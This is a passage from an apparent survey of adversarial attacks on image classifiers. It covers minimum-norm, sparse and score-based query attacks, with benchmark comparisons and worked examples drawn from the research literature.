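Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner instead put size and misclassification into one objective, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. Their ℓ2 attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), minimises

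‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ)

The second term falls as the target class's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once it exceeds that logit by κ. Setting κ = 0 gives an example close to the boundary, and a larger κ gives a more confident error. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimises v, which can take any value. Because the attack uses logits, it also works on networks trained with defensive distillation, which blocks many attacks based on cross-entropy, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes. For ℓ∞, which measures only the largest change to any pixel, Carlini and Wagner replaced the size penalty with a limit on every pixel's change and lowered that limit as the attack progressed.

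The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the constant c. If c is too small, the label doesn't change, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search over c for every image, repeating the optimisation for each value. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

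Their own attack, DDN, does not use c. It keeps a radius and, at each iteration, takes a gradient step of fixed length and rescales the perturbation to that radius. It multiplies the radius by 1 − γ if the last point was adversarial and by 1 + γ otherwise. Once the direction has settled, the point moves back and forth across the boundary. With γ = 0.05, for example, one increase and one decrease together multiply the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the radius slowly approaches the smallest size that fools the classifier. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than 10 minutes and did better than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which took more than 35 hours.

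DDN works only for ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to ℓ∞ and the sparse norms with an attack called FMN. Until it finds an adversarial example, FMN sets the radius with a linear estimate like DeepFool's, adding the remaining margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient to the perturbation's current size. After that, it grows and shrinks the radius as DDN does, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Each time it shrinks the radius, it makes it no larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far. FMN also shortens perturbations that exceed the radius but doesn't stretch those that fall within it. Pintor and colleagues argue that always rescaling to the full radius, as DDN does, hinders the search in norms other than ℓ2.

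### What the two types return and cost

A fixed-budget attack shows whether it could change an image's label within one chosen ε. A minimum-norm attack gives the size of the smallest perturbation it finds for each image, so one run produces a curve of robust accuracy across values of ε. If it finds perturbations of sizes 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 for four images, robust accuracy is at most 75% at ε = 0.015, 50% at 0.03 and 25% at 0.045. A fixed-budget attack would need a separate run for each of those points.

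Fixed-budget attacks suit an evaluator who cares about only one ε, since they use no computation to shrink a perturbation that already succeeds. They also suit an attacker who wants the classifier to make an error with high confidence, because they can keep raising the loss after the predicted label changes.

### How the attacks compare

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they use different networks, budgets and code. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest ε at which each one succeeded. They then took the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each image and plotted a best-known curve of robust accuracy against ε. An attack's optimality score is 100% if its curve matches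 the best-known one and 0% if it finds nothing in the relevant range. Because the best-known curve depends on which attacks they tested, an attack that scores 100% may not have found the smallest possible perturbations.

The table shows average scores on five CIFAR-10 networks, one of them undefended. Cinà and colleagues list only the five best and five worst results for each norm. A dash means that an attack's result is in neither list or that the attack does not cover that norm.

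| Attack | Type | ℓ2 score | ℓ∞ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted | fixed-budget | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| APGD | fixed-budget | 92.9% | 97.5% |
| PGD | fixed-budget | – | 93.2% |
| DDN | minimum-norm | 92.9% | – |
| FMN | minimum-norm | 90.8% | – |
| FGSM | fixed-budget | 37.9% | 62.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | minimum-norm | – | 62.5% |
| DeepFool | minimum-norm | 40.6% | 46.8% |

With a search over ε, APGD was as good as the attacks designed to find small perturbations. DDN matched APGD's ℓ2 score and took 278 seconds, while APGD took 709. On ImageNet, DDN again led under ℓ2 with 98.6%, and targeted APGD led under ℓ∞ with 99.2%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all the high-scoring ones normalised the gradient, so its size did not determine the step length.

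The lowest scores partly reflect the rules. FGSM and DeepFool used only a small part of the 2,000 passes allowed, about 60 for FGSM. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally runs up to 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, but Cinà and colleagues had to fit its whole search into 2,000 passes. Its score therefore shows that it is inefficient, but not that it would fail with more passes.

Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. Under ℓ1, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, scored 26%. The library version runs five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 97% in a library called AdvLib and 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses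 the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, including one that made a library's version of DeepFool crash on certain labels. An attack can therefore fail because of its code or default settings, even if the network is not robust.

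### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly reduced the computation these attacks need. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the perturbation temporarily exceed the budget to help the search escape poor local maxima like the one in the two-pixel example. At a budget of 8/255, their attack allows changes of up to 12/255 for the first 10 steps, returns to 8/255, and briefly tightens to 4/255 at the twenty-first step. It repeats this cycle every 30 steps, halving the deviations from 8/255 each time. The algorithm clips each example to the real budget before testing whether it succeeds.

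They compared it with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, on 105 robust networks. Their single attack left lower robust accuracy on 95 of them, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes on average. The gains in strength were small. On the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack left 73.71% robust accuracy and the new attack left 73.59%. AutoAttack also includes a score-based attack that accounts for most of its forward passes, so a fairer comparison is with its targeted APGD. On one CIFAR-10 network, targeted APGD left 67.78% robust accuracy after 649 forward and 642 backward passes per image, while the new attack left 67.55% after 104 forward and 62 backward passes.

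Removing the relaxation from the attack raised robust accuracy by only 0.12 to 0.27 points on the top three CIFAR-10 networks. Most of the saving probably comes from other design choices, such as trying few target classes and stopping at the first success.

Targeted APGD is strong but slow because it runs once for each of several wrong classes. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reduces the computation by switching losses. The simplest variant runs once, using cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR for the main search. A stronger variant adds a few early steps that push the image away from an unlikely class, the tenth most probable, before switching to ordinary DLR. The table shows the paper's results for one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255.

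| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Same, with early steps away from an unlikely class | 67.44% | 275 s |
| APGD, targeted | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

Using the losses in the opposite order left 69.55%, so the order matters. The stronger variant came within 0.7 points of targeted APGD in all 12 test settings across four datasets.

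Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack, APGDmin, which doesn't need a separate search over ε. APGDmin sets its first radius with the same kind of linear estimate as FMN. It then shrinks the radius towards the best perturbation after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, and at APGD's checkpoints the attack can halve the step and return to the best adversarial example.

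They did not report how APGDmin alone compares with APGD with a search, so the evidence for APGDmin is indirect. They used an algorithm to divide a fixed number of passes among several minimum-norm attacks, favouring those that improved the combined result most per pass. With 4,000 passes per image, APGDmin received 80% of them under ℓ∞ and 40% under ℓ2, including restarts. FMN received the remaining 20% under ℓ∞, and other minimum-norm attacks shared the rest under ℓ2.

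## Sparse attacks that change a few pixels strongly

An attacker with an ℓ0 budget of k can attack a linear score by ranking the input values by their effect and changing the top k. This ranking is unreliable against a neural network, because changing one pixel alters the effect of changing others. The attacker has to find a good combination of pixels, and there are about 9 trillion ways to choose five of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

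Gradients don't help minimize the number of changed pixels. A pixel counts as one change whether it moves by 0.3 or by 0.001, so the slope of the count is zero everywhere except where a pixel's change is exactly zero. There the count jumps and has no slope. The set of permitted perturbations is also non-convex. A budget of k = 1 permits both (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), but not their midpoint, (0.2, 0.2). Finding the smallest ℓ0 perturbation is NP-hard in general, as Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) point out in *SparseFool*, so practical attacks only approximate it.

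### Greedy choice by saliency

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced an attack that chooses pixels greedily, now known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). For each pixel, it computes how fast the target class's output rises as the pixel gets brighter, and how fast the combined output of all other classes rises. A pixel is useful if the first rate is positive and the second is negative, and its score is the product of their magnitudes.

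Few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs. Suppose one pixel has rates of 5 and 0.1, and another has −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but their rates sum to 4.5 and −5.9, which gives the pair a score of 26.55. The attack sets both pixels of the best pair to full brightness, excludes them from further changes and recomputes the rates. It repeats this until the network outputs the target label or the attack reaches its pixel limit.

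On MNIST digits, 97.10% of 270,000 targeted attempts succeeded when the attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels. Successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts.

JSMA never reverses a choice, and it gets slow as images grow because it searches over pairs of values. An image of a digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs of values. Modas and colleagues left JSMA out of their ImageNet tests because of the computation it needs.

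### Evolutionary search with one pixel

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) limits the attack to a single pixel. The attack uses the probabilities the network returns and needs no gradients. It searches by differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, here 400. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. Each round creates new candidates by adding half the difference between two randomly chosen candidates to a third. A new candidate replaces an old one if it brings the network closer to an error. On CIFAR-10, the search averaged between 12,400 and 20,000 queries per image.

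The best-known success rates for the one-pixel attack, 64% to 73% on three networks, overstate its strength. They were measured on Kaggle's noisier version of CIFAR-10 and include images that the networks already misclassified. On the original test images, counting only those the networks labelled correctly, the rates were 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4%. Random one-pixel changes also fooled two of the networks on 49.7% and 41.7% of the noisy images, so many of these were easy to attack without a clever search.

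Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because many small changes add up. Su and colleagues suggest that this build-up may not be necessary to explain them. But their one-pixel attack made a different kind of change, moving each colour value by 123 to 145 steps out of 255 on average, while the build-up argument explains why changes of a few steps can work.

### Linearised boundaries

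SparseFool is much faster because it uses gradients. Modas and colleagues began by minimising the ℓ1 size, the usual substitute for ℓ0. An ℓ1 version of DeepFool fooled an ImageNet network almost 100% of the time by changing 0.037% of the pixels. But the attack ignored the valid pixel range, and clipping the images back into that range cut success to 13%. Dense attacks rarely have this problem because they change each pixel so little.

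SparseFool includes the range in the search:

1. Run ordinary ℓ2 DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, and treat the boundary there as flat.
2. Find the input value that moves the image towards this flat boundary fastest. Change it until the image reaches the boundary or the value reaches its limit.
3. If the boundary is still out of reach, do the same with the next most effective value.
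4. If the network still gives the original label, start again from the new image.

For example, suppose the score has to rise by 1.0 and the two steepest slopes are 3 and 2. Changing only the first value would mean raising it by about 0.33. But if it starts at 0.8 and cannot exceed 1, it can rise by only 0.2, which adds 0.6 to the score. Raising the second value by 0.2 adds the remaining 0.4.

On CIFAR-10, SparseFool's perturbations were 2.4 times sparser than JSMA's and took a fifteenth of the time to compute. A later thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), reports that on ImageNet SparseFool changed 0.21% of the pixels on average and took 7 seconds per image. Random changes to the same number of values fooled the networks far less often. On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack found sparser perturbations than SparseFool.

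### Projection onto the largest changes

Projected gradient descent can also handle an ℓ0 budget if the projection keeps the k largest changes and resets the rest to zero. Croce and Hein built PGD-ℓ0 this way in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019). But the attack can get stuck with its first choice of pixels. Suppose k = 1, the current perturbation changes pixel A by 0.5, and each step can change a pixel by at most 0.1. Even if changing pixel B would be better, its change of 0.1 is smaller than A's, so the projection resets it to zero after every step.

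*Sparse-PGD* (2024) avoids this by splitting the perturbation into two parts, which *SegPAR* (2026) describes as a magnitude for each change and a mask that marks where the changes go. The mask consists of the k locations with the highest continuous scores. Pixel B's score can therefore build up over several steps until B replaces A. One version updates the magnitudes using only the gradient at the chosen pixels. Another also uses the gradient elsewhere, so that a pixel already has a useful magnitude when it enters the mask.

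### What counts as one change

Some sparse attacks limit the number of pixels changed, while others limit the number of individual colour values. Each CIFAR-10 pixel has three colour values, so a limit of 24 pixels allows changes to 72 values, while 24 changed values can be spread over 8 to 24 pixels. The one-pixel attack limits pixels, so it can change three values. On greyscale MNIST images the two counts are the same because each pixel has only one value.

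The changed pixels can also be scattered across the picture. In an adversarial patch they must be adjacent, and *FocusBranch* (2026) describes patch attacks as sparse attacks with this extra constraint. A 5 × 5 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 picture in 784 positions, while an attacker who can scatter 25 changes has about 10⁵⁰ sets of pixels to choose from. Any patch of 25 pixels meets an ℓ0 budget of 25 pixels, so a network that resists every sparse attack within that budget also resists the patch, but resisting patches does not guarantee that it resists scattered changes.

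### How σ-zero works

*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that has useful gradients. Changing a value by x adds x²/(x² + σ) to the total, with σ = 0.001.

| Size of change | Contribution to the count |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 |
| 0.03 | 0.474 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 |

The slope of this function is about 20 at x = 0.02 but only 0.016 at x = 0.5. Minimising it therefore pushes small changes towards zero and barely shrinks large ones.

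The attack minimises a loss plus the smooth count divided by the number of input values. The loss is the true class's lead over the highest wrong class, measured in logits, plus 1. For a cat picture with logits of 2.0 for cat and 1.0 for dog, the loss is (2.0 − 1.0) + 1 = 2.0. Once the label changes, the loss is zero and the attack minimises only the count. The attack therefore alternates between fooling the network and removing changes, without the constant c that the Carlini-Wagner attack has to tune for every image.

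The search starts with no perturbation, a threshold τ of 0.3 and a step size η of 1. It then repeats these steps, 1,000 times in the main tests:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the scaled count.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest entry becomes 1 or −1.
3. Subtract η times the result from the perturbation, and clip so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1.
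4. Reset every change smaller than τ to zero.
5. Reduce η slightly, following a cosine curve.
6. Raise τ by 0.01η if the network now gives a wrong label, and lower it by the same amount otherwise.
7. If the label is wrong and the perturbation changes fewer values than the best one so far, save it.

For example, four pixels at 0.5 might have a rescaled gradient of (1, 0.4, −0.2, 0.05). The first step changes them by (−0.5, −0.4, 0.2, −0.05), where the first change is limited to −0.5 because a pixel can't go below 0. The threshold τ then removes the two smallest changes, leaving (−0.5, −0.4, 0, 0). If this fools the network, the attack raises τ to find a solution with fewer changes. Otherwise it lowers τ so that smaller changes can remain.

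The smooth count does not produce sparse perturbations by itself. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 input values, but without the threshold it changed more than 3,000. Leaving out the gradient rescaling raised the median to 65. Adjusting the threshold τ during the search mattered much less, since a fixed threshold also gave a median of 32.

### How well σ-zero works

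Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other attacks on 18 networks: 2 for MNIST, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 6 for ImageNet. They counted changed values rather than changed pixels. If a network already misclassified an image, they counted it as a success with zero changes. The table shows the median number of changed values on six of the networks, along with σ-zero's success rate at two budgets. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already labels wrongly and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image.

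| Network | σ-zero | Brendel-Bethge | FMN | Elastic-net | σ-zero success, k = 24 | σ-zero success, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, robust | 9 | 89 | 24 | 48 | 98.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 7 | 7 | 126 | 99.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ∞ | 11 | 16 | 26 | 90 | 76.5% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ1 | 32 | 34 | 52 | 800 | 38.6% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 5 | 7 | 12 | 460 | 82.6% | 95.9% |
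| ImageNet, trained for ℓ∞ | 23 | 31 | 58 | 572 | 50.7% | 65.1% |

Brendel-Bethge came closest but took 232 seconds per image on the undefended ImageNet network, while σ-zero took 1.2 seconds. On two other ImageNet networks, the median was 0 for every attack, which means these networks already misclassified at least half of the test images.

SparseFool did surprisingly badly in tests by Cinà and colleagues, changing a median of 3,072 values on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, which is every value in the image. Modas and colleagues had reported much better results. Cinà and colleagues ran the rival attacks with their default settings, which may explain part of the difference.

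σ-zero's lead over attacks with a fixed budget depended on the dataset. With 100 changed values on ImageNet, it beat the best rival by 4 to 12.5 percentage points on all six networks. With 24 changed values on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a rival was ahead by less than one percentage point on 5 of the 12 networks. In some of these cases the rival was Sparse-Random Search (Sparse-RS), which uses no gradients. The claim in *σ-zero* that the attack won 17 of 18 comparisons is therefore somewhat overstated, but no single rival did as well across all the networks.

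Another approach adds a penalty for breaking the constraints and solves the ℓ0 problem more directly. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) applied this approach to 100 MNIST digits and changed about 11 pixels on average, compared with 17 for a simpler thresholding method. A test on one small network and 100 images is too limited to rank the method against σ-zero.

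### Attacks with an ℓ1 budget

The ℓ1 norm is easier to optimise because it is convex and has a useful gradient. Shrinking a change from 0.010 to 0.009 lowers the norm by as much as shrinking one from 0.500 to 0.499, so minimising it often reduces small changes to zero. The elastic-net attack adds an ℓ1 penalty to the squared ℓ2 penalty of the Carlini-Wagner attack. It still tends to leave many small changes scattered across the image, as its high medians in the table show.

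ℓ1-APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Mind the box* (2021), adapts their automatic step-size method to a fixed ℓ1 budget. Its main improvement is in the projection. Earlier attacks first shrank the perturbation to fit the budget and then clipped the pixels to their valid range, which can waste much of the budget. Take two pixels at 0.9 and 0.5, proposed increases of 0.6 and 0.4, and a budget of 0.5. Projecting onto the budget alone reduces both increases by 0.25, to 0.35 and 0.15. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves 0.1 and 0.15, half the permitted total. The exact projection handles both limits together and returns 0.1 and 0.4, which uses the whole budget. It needs little more than sorting the input values.

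An ℓ1 budget does not guarantee a sparse result, as *Sparse-PGD* notes. Duhme and colleagues found that, on most networks, ℓ1-APGD changed more values than a different algorithm at p = 1.01, even though ℓ1-APGD scored as sparser on their inequality-based measures. ℓ1-APGD concentrated most of the change in a few places but also made many tiny changes elsewhere.

### Capping each change

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether ℓ1 attacks need the few large changes they usually make. They limited the size of each change as well as the total. They ran ℓ1-APGD, FMN and SLIDE, an older ℓ1 attack, on six undefended networks, which gave 18 settings. The total budget was 4 for the small CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

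In each setting, they tried six caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and chose the tightest that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. The table shows the chosen cap in units of 1/255, followed by the success rates without and with the cap. The rates cover only images the network originally labelled correctly.

| Network | ℓ1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16: 96.0% → 92.7% | 32: 90.8% → 88.6% | 16: 96.0% → 92.3% |
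| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8: 96.9% → 93.0% | 32: 89.3% → 88.1% | 16: 96.4% → 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8: 97.5% → 93.9% | 32: 93.3% → 91.8% | 8: 96.2% → 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2: 97.4% → 98.3% | 8: 91.4% → 87.3% | 2: 92.2% → 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4: 89.0% → 85.0% | 8: 86.3% → 83.4% | 8: 89.7% → 88.8% |
| ImageNet, transformer | 4: 63.5% → 67.3% | 8: 71.1% → 68.3% | 16: 76.0% → 74.0% |

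With these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median size of the largest change fell by 80%. The effective number of changed values, a measure that gives little weight to tiny changes, nearly tripled. The 97% partly follows from the selection rule, which excluded anything below 95%. It is more informative that a cap of 32/255 or tighter was enough to meet this rule in all 18 settings. When Shirian and colleagues required 99% instead, the median chosen cap rose from 8/255 to 32/255.

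On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues reran ℓ1-APGD without the cap, keeping the total change to each image the same. The median largest change was 0.306 without the cap and 0.063 with it, so using less of the budget does not explain the difference.

The cap has to apply during the search so that the attack can compensate by changing other pixels. On CIFAR-10, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on about 92% of images when it searched under the cap, but on only 46.7% when Shirian and colleagues clipped the finished perturbation. For FMN, the figures were about 92% and 3.8%. FMN looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so its results probably lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any clipping makes them fail.

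The linear score with 100 large weights shows why a cap can weaken an attack so little. Without a cap, an ℓ1 budget of 4 shifts the score by 0.4. With a cap of 16/255, the attacker has to spread the budget over 64 values, but all 64 can have large weights, so the shift is still 0.4. With a cap of 2/255, the attacker needs 510 values, most of them with small weights, and the shift falls to about 0.1. The experiment suggests that undefended networks have many almost equally useful values to change. If so, large individual changes result mostly from how the attack algorithms work and contribute little to their success.

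The uncapped attacks were not always as strong as they could have been. Any capped perturbation also satisfies the uncapped limits, so a perfect attack could never do better with a cap. But on the ImageNet transformer, ℓ1-APGD's success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, then fell to 67.3% at the chosen cap, which is only 85% of the highest rate.

Adversarially trained networks gave mixed results. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for ℓ1 robustness, ℓ1-APGD could work with a cap of 32/255, but its success rate was below 9% with or without the cap. On two networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, even a cap of 64/255 reduced ℓ1-APGD's success rate by more than 5%. This makes sense because ℓ∞ training makes a network resistant to faint changes across the whole image, and a tight cap forces the attacker to use that kind of change.

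### Whether sparse changes are harder to see

An attack that changes fewer pixels can still be easy to see. Cinà and colleagues describe ℓ0 perturbations as clearly visible and say they are meant to show how few values an attacker needs to change. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) found that changing five pixels could be less noticeable than changing one. Its five-pixel attack changed each colour value by about 19 steps out of 255 on average, far less than its one-pixel attack.

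Several attacks therefore limit the size of the changes as well as their number. A variant of PGD-ℓ0 allows larger changes where the surrounding pixels vary than in smooth areas. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) penalises the largest changes without setting a fixed limit. Shirian and colleagues describe SAIF as jointly optimising a mask with an ℓ1 budget and a perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget. It uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection because it moves towards the most promising extreme point of the permitted set.

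There is little evidence from human viewers. Papernot and colleagues showed digits to 349 people online. The participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of their pixels changed. Above that level, they named 71% correctly. The test shows that people could usually still identify the digit after the attack, but they may still have noticed bright specks on it.

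Shirian and colleagues used two learned measures of how different two images look, LPIPS and DISTS. On ImageNet, capping ℓ1-APGD's changes at 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS difference by 68% and the median DISTS difference by 62%. By these measures, spreading the same total change over more pixels made the attack less conspicuous, although no human viewers took part.

Software can also detect sparse changes that people might miss. In *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector caught essentially all Sparse-PGD examples with 10 to 100 changed pixels, and nearly all ℓ1-APGD examples. Neither attack is designed to avoid detection, so these results do not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who knew about it.

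## Query attacks that see the classifier's scores

An attacker with score-based access sees the model's scores but can't compute the gradients that most of the attacks described so far rely on. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) point out in *How stealthy is stealthy?* that commercial image-recognition services often return scores for their top few classes. An attacker can estimate a gradient from such scores, but the direct method takes a huge number of queries.

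### The cost of measuring a gradient

To estimate how fast the loss changes with one input value, the attacker queries the classifier twice, once with that value raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2h, approximates one entry of the gradient. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating the full gradient takes 301,056 queries. Twenty steps of projected gradient descent would take about 6 million queries, while a white-box attacker needs one forward and one backward pass per step.

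Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, calculated that estimating one gradient for a network that takes 299 × 299 images would take 536,406 queries, or about three hours at 20 milliseconds per query. Their attack, ZOO (zeroth order optimization), instead measures the slopes for a small batch of values, updates those values at once and moves on to another batch. A batch of 100 values takes 200 queries. ZOO also searches at a reduced resolution before adding detail, and it samples the more important pixels more often. They reported that it was about as effective as the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack.

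### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the values at once. The attacker draws m random directions u₁ to uₘ, in which each entry comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

ĝ = (1/m) Σ [f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)]/μ · uᵢ

where f is the loss and μ is a small step. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the estimator in this form. Some versions query x + μu and x − μu instead.

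Each term measures the slope along one direction and multiplies the direction by that slope. Suppose the true gradient is (2, 1). The slope along (1, −1) is 1, which contributes (1, −1), and the slope along (1, 1) is 3, which contributes (3, 3). Their average is (2, 1), the true gradient.

Two well-chosen directions are enough for two input values, but the error grows with the number of values, d. With m directions and small μ, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/m times the squared length of the gradient. For 150,528 values and 60 directions, the error is typically about 50 times as long as the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.02, so a small step along the estimate changes the loss about 2% as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

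Measuring 60 randomly chosen pixel values one by one would give about the same cosine, so random directions don't provide more information per query. NES saves queries because it acts on a very poor estimate instead of using more queries to get a good one, and a poor estimate is often sufficient against an undefended network. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran NES with 60 directions per step on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. NES fooled the network on 99.3% of images after an average of 1,406 queries, or about 23 steps.

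Theory suggests that the number of queries grows much faster with image size. Javeri and colleagues proved that, after T steps of such an attack, the average squared gradient is at most a constant times √(d³/T), where d is the number of values in the image. Doubling an image's height and width multiplies d by 4, so the same guarantee would require 64 times as many steps. But this is a worst-case guarantee about reaching a flat point of the loss, and an attacker only has to cross a decision boundary. In the tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, ImageNet images had 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, and NES needed about four times as many queries.

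### Reusing what earlier queries revealed

NES estimates the gradient from scratch at each step. Because the gradient usually changes little between steps, bandit attacks update the previous estimate instead. They use two queries to test a random adjustment to the estimate in both directions, and shift it towards the direction that increased the attacker's success more. They then move the image along the updated estimate.

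These attacks also exploit the similarity of gradients at neighbouring pixels. Estimating one value per colour channel for each 4 × 4 block reduces the number of unknowns in a 224 × 224 image from 150,528 to 9,408. The coarser estimate misses fine detail, but it has a sixteenth of the squared sampling error for the same number of queries. In tests on ResNet-50 by Dashtbani and colleagues, the bandit attack averaged 428 queries, less than a third as many as NES.

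### Testing one change at a time

An attacker can also try changes without using the gradient. SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) picks an untried direction from a set of mutually perpendicular ones, such as the individual pixel values. It adds a step of fixed length in that direction and keeps the change if the classifier's probability for the true class falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. A variant called SimBA-DCT uses wave patterns spread over the image instead of single pixel values.

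Each direction takes at most two queries. Because the directions are perpendicular, 100 accepted steps of length 0.2 give a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of only 2. The same property limits the attack. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) notes that each step adds only a small change and that later steps cannot undo a poor one.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues make much larger changes and allow later ones to overwrite them. The ℓ∞ version of Square Attack works as follows:

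1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each colour channel, set each stripe's perturbation to +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, with a side length taken from a fixed schedule.
3. In each colour channel, set the perturbation of the whole square to +ε or −ε at random, and clip the pixels to their valid range.
4. Send the image. Keep the new square if it reduces the true class's lead over the highest wrong class below the best value so far, and otherwise restore the old one.
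5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

For a 224 × 224 image and a limit of 10,000 queries, each of the first squares is 50 pixels wide and covers 5% of the image. The attack halves the squares' area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 rounds, so their width falls to 35, 25, 18, 13, 9, 6, 4 and 3 pixels. Large squares make fast progress at first, and small ones later correct the details.

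If the true class leads by 0.40 and a new square cuts the lead to 0.37, the attack keeps the square. If the lead rises to 0.41, the attack discards the square and has lost only one query. It needs to know only whether the lead fell, which is much easier to learn than 150,528 slopes. Every query also tests a complete candidate that the attack can keep, while a gradient estimator uses most of its queries on tiny probes that it then discards. The attack relies on accurate scores to compare leads, so some defences distort them, including the one that *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) proposes.

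For a linear score, the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation moves every value by exactly ε, and Square Attack searches almost entirely among perturbations of this form. Within a square, all the changes in one colour channel have the same sign, so their effects add up wherever the network sums neighbouring pixels with similar weights.

Squares are especially suited to attacking convolutional networks, because these networks apply small filters at every position in the image. A 6 × 6 pixel square completely covers 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter. A 3 × 12 rectangle has the same area but covers only 10, and a 2 × 18 rectangle covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given area, a shape as close as possible to a square covers the most positions.

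They also replaced parts of the attack to see what each contributed. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, the full attack needed 73 queries on average. Rectangles raised this to 93, and squares with an independent sign for every pixel raised it to 153. Scattered pixels with independent signs took 401. Replacing the initial stripes with random noise raised the average only to 91, but the median from 11 to 26. The choice of random changes therefore matters far more than the acceptance rule, which all these versions share.

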